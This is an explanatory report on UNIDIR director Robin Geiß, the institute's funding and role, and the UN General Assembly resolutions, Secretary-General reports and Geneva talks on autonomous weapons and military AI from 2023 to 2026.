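# Robin Geiß, UNIDIR and the UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI

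## Who Robin Geiß is and how UNIDIR fits into the General Assembly's work

Robin Geiß is a German international lawyer who directs the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva. UN pages and the English-language press spell his name Geiss. Since 2023 the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, has adopted a series of resolutions on autonomous weapons. In 2024 it began another series on military use of AI in general. States write and vote on these resolutions, while UNIDIR trains and briefs diplomats, hosts meetings and publishes research.

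### Geiß's career

After a doctorate in law at Kiel and a master's degree at New York University, Geiß joined the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Geneva organisation that promotes international humanitarian law. This law limits how wars are fought and includes the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. He was a legal adviser there in 2004–2005 and again from 2007 to 2010, according to *Secretary-General Appoints Robin Geiss of Germany Director*, the UN press notice of his appointment. He then held a chair at Potsdam and moved to Scotland in 2013. He ran the Glasgow Centre for International Law and Security until he left for UNIDIR, according to *Professor Robin Geiss*, his University of Glasgow staff page. He was also the Swiss Chair of International Humanitarian Law at the Geneva Academy. In 2016 he co-edited a book on the law and ethics of autonomous weapons, well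 before the Assembly took up the subject.

Secretary-General António Guterres announced Robin Geiß's appointment to head UNIDIR on 5 February 2021, according to the United Nations leadership profile *Robin Geiss*. Geiß succeeded Renata Dwan of Ireland. According to UNIDIR's *Robin Geiss*, he started in April 2021, still holds the post and is also an affiliate professor at Glasgow. In a September 2021 interview, Genève internationale's *The Interview*, he described himself as a kind of "chief innovator" in the job. His official biography says he sets the institute's direction, raises its money and leads it.

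### What UNIDIR is

The institute began as a French initiative at the Assembly's special session on disarmament in 1978. It opened in 1980 as part of the UN's training institute. According to a United Nations history, the Assembly decided in 1982 that the institute should be autonomous but work closely with the UN's disarmament department, now the Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The UN General Assembly's resolution *United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (1984), which approved the institute's statute, passed by 141 votes to 1 with 3 abstentions.

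A backgrounder by UNIDIR (2020) describes the resulting status as "an autonomous institution within the United Nations conducting independent research". UNIDIR chooses and publishes its research without clearing it with a UN department, but the Secretary-General appoints its director, who reports to the Assembly every year. The Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters also serves as the institute's board of trustees. According to UNODA, the board reviews the institute's projects, personnel, finances and plans in that role. Geiß sits on the board ex officio.

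UNIDIR is small. Its *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026) lists 77 full-time positions and an income of $12.7 million for 2025, down from $14.3 million in 2024. Nearly all the money is voluntary. The UN's regular budget contributed about $786,000, roughly 6 per cent, which mostly covers the salaries of Geiß and his executive officer. The 2025 edition of the report put the voluntary share for 2024 at 95 per cent.

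The institute has been trying to get more money from the UN's regular budget. An assessment that followed from the UN General Assembly's *Activities and operations of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2024) identified a need to fund five more posts from that budget. The UN's funding crisis followed in early 2025, and by 2026 UNIDIR was instead arguing to be exempted from a 20 per cent cut.

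UNIDIR had 44 donors in 2025, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so no single government can close it by withdrawing its funding. The European Union and Germany gave about $2 million each, together over a third of voluntary contributions, while the United States gave roughly $150,000, Russia $100,000 and China $20,000. Only 7 per cent of donor revenue came without restrictions on its use. Donors tied 44 per cent tightly to particular purposes and another 49 per cent loosely to a programme. This means that UNIDIR mostly studies what donors have agreed to fund, though it doesn't mean that they dictate its findings.

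Unlike UNIDIR, the Office for Disarmament Affairs is a department of the UN Secretariat. It is headed by the High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, Izumi Nakamitsu, and its staff work for the Secretary-General. They support disarmament meetings, collect states' views and prepare the Secretary-General's reports. Disarmament has its own section in the regular budget, as the United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025) shows. At UNIDIR, most researchers are contractors, and only people in senior and core posts have UN staff contracts.

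The two work together a good deal. The Office gave UNIDIR $191,000 in 2025, and they jointly run a yearly course for diplomats. UNIDIR says it is ready to align more closely with the Office under the Secretary-General's efficiency drive, provided it keeps the autonomy its statute gives it.

### Autonomous weapons and military AI

Autonomous weapons, which UN documents call "lethal autonomous weapons systems", select targets and apply force to them without further human action once activated. States have argued over the exact wording of the definition for years. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text defining them.

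Military AI is AI that armed forces use for any purpose, including weapons, intelligence, planning and decision support. The UN calls this "AI in the military domain". UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* gives examples such as decision support for military operations, counter-piracy and border security.

Software that sifts drone footage and proposes targets to an officer is military AI, but it is not an autonomous weapon if the officer decides on each strike. Not every autonomous weapon needs AI, because a sensor and a simple rule can be enough to pick a target and fire.

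The Assembly handles these subjects in separate series of resolutions largely because states were already discussing them in different places. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particular weapons, have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for over a decade. Military AI had no forum inside the UN, and UNODA notes that groups of states discussed it elsewhere until the Assembly took it up in 2024. The report on military AI that the Assembly then requested, in resolution 79/239, focused on areas other than autonomous weapons. This probably made the new series easier to accept for states that want autonomous weapons dealt with in Geneva.

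The Assembly is pushing towards an international instrument on autonomous weapons, while on military AI it has so far mainly encouraged states to identify the opportunities and problems.

### The cycle of resolutions and reports

Both series use the same basic procedure, which follows the Assembly's year from September onwards.

1. **Draft.** A group of sponsor states writes a draft resolution, negotiates the wording with other delegations and submits it to the First Committee, the Assembly committee on disarmament and security.
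2. **First Committee vote.** Every member state has a seat. Voting is the last of three phases in the committee's session, as its chair explained at a 2025 meeting in a United Nations transcript, and delegations can explain their votes before casting them. They can also ask for a separate vote on part of a text. In 2025 the committee adopted 63 drafts, 49 of them by recorded vote, and delegations requested 160 votes on whole proposals or parts of them, according to a United Nations meeting summary.
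3. **Vote of the full Assembly.** The same states vote again, usually in December, and the outcome rarely changes. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) records the committee's approval of the first autonomous weapons draft on 1 November 2023. The Assembly adopted it that December as resolution 78/241. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* could call final approval of the 2025 military AI texts "almost certain" on the strength of the committee votes alone.
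4. **Call for views.** If the resolution includes a request for a report, the Secretary-General invites states to send in their views by a deadline. International organisations, the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and companies can have a say as well.
5. **Secretary-General's report.** The Office for Disarmament Affairs prepares a document that summarises the views and prints them in an annex. On military AI, UNODA also put the submissions that missed the deadline online.
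6. **Further resolution.** Sponsors return with a new draft, which can build on the report and add a request, for instance for meetings. The Assembly keeps the subject alive by placing it on a future agenda, as it did in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, resolution 80/57, for the session that opened in September 2026.

These resolutions don't bind states, because under the UN Charter the Assembly can only make recommendations to them on disarmament. Even a government that voted for a resolution is legally free to ignore it. But a request for a report from the Secretary-General is an instruction to the UN's own administration, which carries it out. The most dependable effects of the resolutions are therefore procedural, such as a report, a meeting, or the item's return to the agenda the next year. Their effect on governments is political and much harder to measure.

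### Majority votes and the consensus rule

The Assembly adopted resolution 80/57 on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). A single objection would have blocked it in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, but six votes against were not enough to block it in the Assembly.

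At the Convention's review conference in November 2026, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, but states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold is openly critical of the outcome, but Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes much the same result, with two more years of discussion, to 2028, and no commitment to binding rules. Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty.

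Consensus has advantages. The Convention's members can adopt a protocol that legally binds the states that join it, and a text that Russia and the United States have accepted is more likely to affect the armies building these weapons. But any agreement tends towards what the most reluctant member will tolerate.

A majority in the General Assembly can't overrule the Geneva talks, but it can press the states taking part. In resolution 80/57 it called on the Convention's members to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". It could also bypass the talks. In 2013, after a few states had blocked consensus at the conference negotiating the Arms Trade Treaty, supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by vote. The treaty still bound only the states that later joined it.

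### Where a research institute can enter

UNIDIR's statute gives it no part in drafting resolutions or voting on them, and under the Charter only member states vote in the Assembly. UNIDIR can contribute through its research mandate in Article II, which covers providing data, promoting informed participation by all states, assisting negotiations with factual studies, and doing longer-term work on disarmament.

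Much of this happens before anyone submits a draft resolution. UNIDIR briefs all the UN's regional groups every quarter, and 47 diplomats from 44 states and delegations took its 2025 course with the Office for Disarmament Affairs. UNIDIR's *Disarmament Orientation Course 2026* (2026) announces the seventh edition. A delegate from a small mission may have to follow nuclear weapons, outer space and AI at once, so a briefing can determine whether that delegate helps negotiate a text or only receives voting instructions. During the First Committee's session, the institute also holds side events (UNIDIR, 2024), which run alongside the official meetings but have no formal standing in them.

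A research institute can also contribute through the call for views, by helping others prepare their submissions or, where the call extends beyond states, by submitting its own. UNIDIR says that its first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics, in 2025, was an "ideal platform" for participants to refine their responses to the call on military AI. More than 500 people attended in Geneva. This is evidence that the conference gave participants a fairly good opportunity to prepare, but it doesn't show that UNIDIR wrote any state's submission.

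Institute staff can also speak at meetings or advise the people running them. UNIDIR counts the autonomous weapons process among those it supports. Some of the contact is private. In the Genève internationale interview, Geiß called the institute "a discreet venue for dialogue amongst policymakers". Any influence it has there is nearly impossible for outsiders to trace.

The influence of published research is easier to trace. UNIDIR released 132 publications in 2025. In a related field, it was technical adviser to a group of government experts on the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which states report their arms transfers. By UNIDIR's own account, its research on the growing use of small armed uncrewed vessels led to a proposal to amend what the register covers. Governments retained the decision on whether to amend it.

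## The autonomous weapons resolutions since 2023 and the report that followed

The series on autonomous weapons began with resolution 78/241, a two-page text that the Assembly adopted on 22 December 2023. In the preamble, states affirm that international law applies to these weapons. They accept that new technology could sometimes help protect civilians, but worry that autonomous weapons could set off an arms race, make it easier to start a conflict, or reach armed groups.

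The text of the UN General Assembly has four operative paragraphs:

1. The Assembly stresses the "urgent need" to address the concerns these weapons raise, in particular through the Group of Governmental Experts. This is the body under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in which states negotiate text on autonomous weapons.
2. It requests the Secretary-General to seek the views of member and observer states, including on "the role of humans in the use of force". He must then submit a substantive report, with the views in an annex, to the session opening in September 2024.
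3. It requests him to invite views from international and regional organisations, the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry too, and to print them in their original language.
4. It puts the subject on the agenda of the same session.

The resolution gave only the Secretary-General a task with a deadline. It contains no definition of autonomous weapons, no call for a treaty and no request to UNIDIR. In the preamble the Assembly recognises the "valuable contributions made by United Nations entities", a phrase that presumably covers UNIDIR but doesn't name it.

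The General Assembly vote was 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, according to the UN record. Support had been higher in the First Committee, where the vote was 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions, after 11 separate votes on parts of the text, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against it there, and China and Israel were among those abstaining. Most of the drop was probably due to lower attendance, since ten fewer states took part in the Assembly vote, which was held three days before Christmas.

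### How the Secretary-General's report came about

On 1 February 2024, the Office for Disarmament Affairs asked states for their views. It published the replies it had received by 25 May in A/79/88, a 179-page UN General Assembly document dated 1 July. *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* (Klare and Liang, 2024) reports that the document came out on 6 August. The summary of states' views takes up about 13 pages and Guterres's own conclusions a little over one. The rest is mostly the replies.

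The annexes list 45 replies from states or groups of states, one from the European Union, one from the Red Cross and 28 from civil society. Klare and Liang count 73 states that contributed to the report, since some replied jointly. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups that wants a treaty, counted 58 submissions from states or groups of states in an analysis that Klare and Liang cite. The coalition probably included late replies, which the Office posts on its website.

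The summary attributes positions to "several States" or "many States" without naming them. Every government can find its view in the text, but readers cannot tell which governments hold which views. According to the campaign, 47 of the 58 submissions supported some form of prohibition or regulation, a broad category that can include governments that do not want a treaty. China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed a treaty or were undecided, so the majority lacked several of the states whose armies matter most on this issue.

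### What states disagreed about

States had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons, and several argued that negotiations could start without an exact one. States also disagreed about the word "lethal". Some considered it an important reference to a weapon's ability to kill. Others replied that whether a weapon kills depends on how people use it, and that force can break humanitarian law without killing anyone.

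They also disagreed about whether an autonomous weapon has to use AI. Several states wanted to exclude some air and missile defences, which follow fixed rules and have been in service for decades without legal controversy. Several warned against counting "nominal human input", where a person takes part but doesn't materially affect which target the weapon selects or attacks. If such input counted, an army could exempt a weapon from the rules by adding a button for an operator to press.

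Many states stressed human control, meaning that people keep enough judgement and influence over a use of force to answer for it. In practice, states said, people would need to:

- know what the weapon can do and the conditions it is operating in
- limit its targets, and the duration, area and scale of its use
- change its mission
- interrupt it or switch it off.

Some also resisted a single standard of human control, arguing that control can help an army obey the law in some contexts but isn't an end in itself.

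States disagreed most about whether to write new law. Several considered existing humanitarian law sufficient, while several others wanted a binding instrument that would clarify how that law applies and fill gaps in it. Another suggestion was to agree first on what the existing rules require of these weapons. Many states supported a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

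Many states wanted to ban weapons that can't be used in line with humanitarian law, but several pointed out that using such weapons is already illegal. A ban on weapons that work completely outside human control would add more to existing law, as would a ban on weapons designed to target people directly, which several states proposed. For weapons that remained legal, states suggested limits on targets, area and duration, along with testing, legal reviews and operator training.

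Some of the replies also argued that autonomous weapons might be more precise, put fewer soldiers at risk and avoid mistakes caused by an operator's mental or physical state. Several states feared that the weapons would lower the threshold for using force and that machines reacting to other machines could escalate a conflict.

The last major disagreement was about where to hold the talks. Many states considered the expert group in Geneva the right forum, and several noted that the states with the most advanced capabilities take part in it. Several thought that parallel talks could fragment the work. Others valued the General Assembly because almost every state is a member and it can connect the subject to related issues.

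In his conclusions, Guterres went beyond summarizing these views. He called machines with the power and discretion to take human lives "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant", and again urged states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. The treaty would prohibit weapons that function without human control "and that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law", and regulate all others. Read literally, this would ban only weapons that meet both conditions. That is much narrower than his statement in the same paragraph that the autonomous targeting of humans is a line "that must not be crossed".

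The Assembly had asked the Secretary-General to report the full range of views, and he added his own call for a treaty. He also supported the talks in Geneva, urging the Convention's members to fulfil the expert group's mandate as soon as possible and other states to join as observers.

The annexes contain no submission from UNIDIR, possibly because the Assembly's list of invited contributors did not explicitly include UN bodies. No other UN body has an entry either. The summary and Guterres's conclusions don't mention the institute or cite any of its studies, though governments may still have drawn on its research when they wrote their replies.

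### Resolution 79/62 and the New York consultations

Guterres had suggested that states could hold informal consultations on the report. The Assembly took this up in resolution 79/62, which it adopted on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's record. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) reports that Austria put the draft forward with 27 co-sponsors.

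India, which had voted no in committee in 2023, now abstained. So did Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states. These six countries see Russia as a threat and may have been reluctant to encourage limits on weapons they could need against it.

In the resolution, the UN General Assembly ordered two days of consultations in New York in 2025, open to all states, international organisations, the Red Cross and civil society. It invited the expert group's chair to brief the participants and asked that the consultations be held after a session of the group if possible. It also called on the group to finish its work "preferably by the end of 2025". The Assembly noted Guterres's repeated calls for a treaty but did not endorse them.

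*UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (Klare, 2024) reports that Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian official who played a key role in drafting the resolution, regretted that it provided for only two days of discussions and lacked a clearer focus on regulation. But he welcomed having another place to raise the subject.

The consultations took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. Officials from 96 countries attended, including at least two dozen that had not joined the Convention, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). Those countries' attendance was perhaps the meeting's clearest achievement. Separate sessions covered law, humanitarian concerns, security, technology and ethics, so delegates also had time to discuss human rights and policing, which the Geneva talks had largely neglected.

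Two UNIDIR researchers spoke on the second day. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists Ioana Puscas first for the security session and Shimona Mohan second for the technology session. It doesn't list Geiß as a speaker.

UNODA posted many of the statements on its page for the meeting, but none from UNIDIR. Acheson (2025) gives a short and hostile account of UNIDIR's position in *AWS Diplomacy Report, Vol. 2, No. 2*, a newsletter that campaigns for a ban. According to Acheson, UNIDIR suggested building larger and more "inclusive" datasets, or asking AI companies to fix their algorithms, to deal with algorithmic bias, which means that a system makes more mistakes about some groups of people than about others. Acheson objected that larger datasets would give armies and police even more data about people who had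 not consented, and favoured banning all autonomous weapons that can target humans.

The objection is serious, because a weapon that recognises everyone equally well could still be unacceptable. But the suggestion, as Acheson reports it, addressed a technical problem, and we can't tell from it whether UNIDIR's speakers thought better data would make such weapons acceptable.

The argument over the forum continued in New York. Australia spoke for 21 states, including France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, according to the Australian Mission to the United Nations' *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). They argued that a process outside the expert group "would take us backwards rather than forwards". None of the 21 had voted against the resolution that created the meeting, and only five had abstained. Most of them seem to have been willing to accept two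 days of talks in New York as long as these did not become a rival negotiation. Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United States also objected to a parallel process, according to Acheson.

Egypt's delegate replied that technology had moved far faster than diplomacy. Brazil's complained that states were treating consensus as a veto, even over agendas.

### Resolution 80/57 and the text from Geneva

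The Assembly's next resolution, 80/57, sent the work back to the Convention and did not provide for another round of consultations in New York. Support was almost unchanged from the year before, but votes against doubled to six and abstentions fell from 15 to seven. A small change in the preamble also made the text more cautious. The 2024 resolution had listed international criminal law among the bodies of law that apply to autonomous weapons, but the 2025 one left it out.

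Pressure was also growing inside the expert group. According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), 42 states said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's "rolling text", the draft that its chair revised from session to session. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had explained in New York that the group was working under its first three-year mandate (Permanent Representation of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). Its task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus and report to the Convention's review conference at the end of 2026. In March 2026, in den Bosch warned in a Reuters interview that if states waited, "We will be overtaken by technological developments."

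The group missed the Assembly's preferred date of 2025 but agreed on a text on 5 September 2026. Tom Berendsen, the Dutch foreign minister, announced the agreement, which AFP described as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The text wasn't public at that point.

In a working paper from before the final session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) urged states to preserve the draft as a baseline. It called paragraph 25, which described the weapons that the rest of the text would cover, "a workable and principled definition" and warned against reducing its scope. A narrower definition would have weakened every later provision by limiting it to fewer weapons.

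The First Committee took up a new draft on autonomous weapons in New York in October 2026. According to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 163 states supported it. This is the campaign's figure, not an official UN count, but it is in line with the earlier votes.

### UNIDIR's work for the expert group

While states argued about whether to write new law, UNIDIR studied what existing humanitarian law requires when autonomous weapons are used. UNIDIR's *Regional perspectives on the application of international humanitarian law* describes a project in which researchers reviewed the discussions, drafted a background paper and gathered views from different regions and sectors. The aim was a "common understanding" of how the law applies.

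UNIDIR also presented research alongside the group's sessions. The UNODA page for the 2025 sessions lists a UNIDIR side event on 3 September about the legal issues that autonomous weapons raise in air, land and naval warfare. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* describes another event, on 3 March 2026, that previewed a field manual on autonomous weapons and humanitarian law, including its structure and illustrative scenarios.

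In summer 2026 UNIDIR published a compendium of scenarios, which probably came out of the same work. It places autonomous weapons in realistic military operations and examines where complying with humanitarian law would be difficult. *Navigating International Humanitarian Law in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* (Puscas, 2026) presents it as a reference tool for states' national deliberations and for international policy.

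Scenarios are useful here because states that accept a general rule may disagree about how to apply it. Every state accepts that an attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, but states find it harder to agree on how long a weapon may search an area before an officer has to check that no civilians have entered it. Scenarios don't favour either camp in advance, since a difficult case could show that existing law already gives an answer or that it leaves a gap.

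The compendium was available at least two months before the group agreed on its text, so delegates had time to use it. The group's members decided on the wording themselves, and there is no public record that they used the compendium or that any passage in the text came from UNIDIR.

### The review conference of November 2026

The review conference ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026, after five days of talks. Its president, Julien Thöni, said that the 128 participating states had agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on a legally binding ban, but the Associated Press reported that the mandate to "elaborate" an instrument leaves open whether it will be binding.

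Since 2023 the expert group's mandate had been to formulate elements of an instrument. States have now agreed to work on the instrument itself, and Russia and the United States did not block the agreement. This step forward supports Nakamitsu's description of it as a "significant achievement".

Stop Killer Robots called the outcome a "watered-down mandate", and it is weaker than the seven-country proposal to open negotiations. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International told the Associated Press that states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, said that "diplomats are very slow".

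The campaigners have the stronger case on whether binding rules are now likely, the question that matters most to them. States could satisfy the mandate with a political declaration, and any one of them can still block a treaty. Guterres, who leaves office at the end of 2026, had asked for a finished treaty by then, but states have not yet agreed to negotiate one.

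## The 2024 resolution on military AI, its report and UNIDIR's support

Resolution 79/239, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), grew out of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held outside the UN. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in 2023, and South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in 2024. Spain hosted a third in A Coruña in February 2026. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, the Dutch wanted to widen the discussion beyond autonomous weapons and include companies and researchers. The organisers left out Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, and some other states stayed away.

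The Seoul summit ended in September 2024 with a Blueprint for Action. Five weeks later, on 16 October, 22 states submitted a draft resolution to the First Committee. The sponsors included the Netherlands, South Korea, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Brazil, Kenya, Singapore and Türkiye, but not China, India or Russia. The General Assembly adopted the draft's nine operative paragraphs unchanged on 24 December, so any bargaining that affected them was over by mid-October.

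### What the resolution asks for

The resolution covers the "whole life cycle" of military AI and names eleven stages, from "pre-design" to decommissioning. The early stages matter because a system's training data can determine which mistakes it makes years later in the field. The resolution does not cover civilian AI, an awkward limit because armed forces can adapt civilian products.

In the first paragraph, the Assembly affirms that international law applies "to matters governed by it" at every stage of military AI's life cycle. This settles little, since states can still disagree about which matters international law governs. The Assembly also encourages states to assess the effects of military AI, discuss its responsible use and help developing countries.

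The Assembly gave a firm instruction only to the Secretary-General. He had to seek states' views on the opportunities and challenges of military AI, "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems", and invite views from outside government. He also had to submit a report in 2025 that included a catalogue of proposed norms. States could still raise autonomous weapons in their replies, and several did.

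In paragraph 4, the most relevant one for UNIDIR, the Assembly encourages the Secretariat "and other entities of the United Nations system" to share knowledge about military AI "through voluntary contributions", for instance by convening exchanges. UNIDIR fits this description well because it is part of the UN system and is funded almost entirely by voluntary contributions. But the Assembly didn't name the institute, set it a task or a deadline, provide any funds or ask for a report on the results, so UNIDIR was not obliged to act.

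The institute's statute already allowed this kind of work. The paragraph probably added political support, since UNIDIR could now tell donors that the Assembly wanted such activities. The Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) could say the same. It held two webinars in March 2025 and a closed meeting in July, according to its *Key Takeaways of The Military AI, Peace & Security Dialogues 2025*.

### How UNIDIR supported the call for views

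UNIDIR briefed the UN's regional groups on 16–18 December 2024, the week before the General Assembly adopted the resolution. The First Committee had already dealt with the text, so the briefings could hardly have influenced its wording, but they could prepare delegations for what came next.

The Office for Disarmament Affairs asked for views on 12 February 2025 and set 11 April as the cut-off for the report. UNIDIR published a briefing note, *AI in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025), to guide governments that wanted to reply. Giacomo Persi Paoli heads the institute's Security and Technology Programme, where Yasmin Afina is a researcher. The note gives background on military AI, lists points for states to consider and suggests further reading, some of it from UNIDIR. Persi Paoli and Afina wanted the Secretary-General's report to contain a "geographically representative range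 of perspectives".

On that count, the result was mixed. The annex has replies from 31 states and the European Union. Five Latin American countries replied in time, but Egypt was the only African country that did. The note may well have helped some of these states, but a ministry with no specialist on the subject still had only eight weeks to produce a national position.

UNIDIR also made its own submission, dated 11 April, which the UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025) prints under "scientific community". The Assembly had invited the same categories of contributors to the autonomous weapons report in 2023, so UNIDIR could probably have made a submission to that report too.

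The submission is nearly identical to the executive summary of a longer study that UNIDIR released in July 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications: An Evidence-Based Road Map for Future Policy Action* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025). The study condenses the institute's earlier research into a survey of opportunities and risks, followed by ten steps, so the "evidence" in its subtitle is mostly in older UNIDIR studies.

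Their main proposal is a process under UN auspices for regular discussion of military AI. States could use it to:

- agree on core principles for responsible military AI
- turn these later into voluntary norms, such as a code of conduct
- develop confidence-building measures, which are practical steps that make armed forces' behaviour more open and predictable
- train officials in countries with less expertise.

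The paper suggests that regional organisations adapt such measures to local conditions. Most of its ten steps are for national governments, which would write a military AI strategy, set up review bodies, test systems throughout their life cycle, train personnel and revise rules of engagement. The paper says agreed principles could be a foundation for "future multilateral instruments", but it doesn't call for a treaty.

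This is cautious advice that many governments could accept. It is also close to what the resolution's main sponsors, the Netherlands and South Korea, wanted. Both countries fund the programme that produced it, as does Microsoft. That is a reason not to treat UNIDIR's support for a UN process as wholly independent, even if the funders didn't dictate it. The July version carries the usual disclaimer that the views are the authors' and not necessarily UNIDIR's, but the same text appears in the UN document under the institute's name.

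UNIDIR also worked with the summit organisers. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* reports on regional consultations that Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands convened and France, Kenya and Pakistan hosted. UNIDIR published it in February 2026, four months before states met in Geneva to discuss the Secretary-General's report.

### What the Secretary-General reported

The report, A/80/78, is dated 5 June 2025 and is 151 pages long. The summary of states' views takes up about eight pages and, like the 2024 report on autonomous weapons, doesn't attribute views to particular states.

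States saw speed and scale as AI's main advantages. It can search large amounts of surveillance data, plan supplies and predict when equipment will fail. Several states thought better information about the battlefield could help armies avoid harming civilians. Others mentioned using AI to clear unexploded ordnance, monitor ceasefires and investigate civilian casualties.

Many of the risks come from the same speed. A commander who receives recommendations faster has less time to question them, and an opponent may misread a rapid move as the start of an attack. States also worried about biased or deliberately corrupted data, operators who trust a system too much, dependence on outside suppliers, and AI that helps armed groups make biological weapons.

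Four academic institutions, including Queen Mary University of London and Utrecht University, examined decision-support systems in their joint reply in the annex. These systems analyse data and recommend targets or courses of action to a person who decides. The institutions objected that such systems seem to satisfy the demand for human control simply because somebody reviews the output, although in practice the complexity and pace could reduce that person to a "reactive cog". They also pointed out that there was no forum for decision-support systems comparable to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

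The catalogue of proposed norms lists ideas on which states hadn't agreed, including legal reviews of new weapons, testing throughout the life cycle, clear limits on where a system may operate, training for operators and a secure way to disable a system when it is retired. Many states stressed human control, while others considered "meaningful human control" too vague and feared that it would hold back legitimate research. Several rejected the idea of norms for "responsible" development and use because it lacked consensus. That objection challenges a central idea of the REAIM process, whose name includes the word "responsible".

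States were equally divided about what to do next. Some wanted a binding framework, and others saw no need for new law at present. Several proposed a working group open to all states, but there was also a view that any new UN process would be inappropriate for now.

Guterres took clearer positions in his conclusions, where he urged nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, will make any decision to use nuclear weapons. He again condemned machines with the discretion to kill. He also called the military use of civilian AI "a growing cause for concern", although the Assembly had left civilian AI out of the resolution. He recommended that states take concrete steps in the session opening that September towards "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI.

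UNIDIR had recommended much the same thing two months earlier, as had several states, so it is impossible to say which proposal, if any, persuaded him.

### Shared concerns or influence?

Comparing the passages on decision support is a useful test of whether UNIDIR affected the rest of the report. In its submission, the institute wrote that AI can make command decisions faster and better and help with legal assessments, but that rapid decisions could lead to miscalculation and unintended escalation. The summary of states' views includes the same points, except that in place of legal assessments it mentions a more general hope that AI could improve compliance with humanitarian law. Both texts describe AI as a "force multiplier".

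This is weak evidence of influence. The Assembly's resolution 79/239 had already listed miscalculation, escalation, an arms race and the spread of the technology to armed groups, so everyone who replied started from the same list. "Force multiplier" is also a common military term. The Office for Disarmament Affairs compiled the summary only from states' replies, so UNIDIR's submission could not have influenced it directly. The briefing note could have influenced it indirectly, if a government used the note to write its reply.

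According to the summary, states noted AI's potential "to transform every aspect of military affairs". The same words appear in the Seoul summit's blueprint, REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), and governments that had endorsed the blueprint presumably reused its language. The summary shares no phrase that distinctive with UNIDIR's submission.

The summary also covers AI in nuclear command, a subject that UNIDIR's submission doesn't mention. Several states raised it and stressed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. In December 2025, according to the United Nations, the Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt a separate resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the states that voted against it.

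The similarity between UNIDIR's texts and the report therefore shows shared concerns. There is stronger evidence that UNIDIR was in contact with the governments involved, because states said in their replies that they had taken part in its activities.

### Resolution 80/58 and the American reversal

On 1 December 2025 the Assembly adopted its second resolution on military AI, 80/58, by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. It decided to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026 for states to discuss the report and possible next steps. According to the meeting page of the Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the Assembly asked the Office to support the meeting and write a "factual summary" for the First Committee. That wording leaves UNODA little room to make its own recommendations.

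This was much less than the dedicated process Guterres had recommended or the regular dialogue UNIDIR wanted. A single meeting could show whether enough states were interested in something longer.

The United States co-sponsored the 2024 draft and voted for it. In 2025 it voted against the new text, together with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The American delegation said the resolution "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" of global governance, the Arms Control Association reported. It also argued that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty, according to Just Security.

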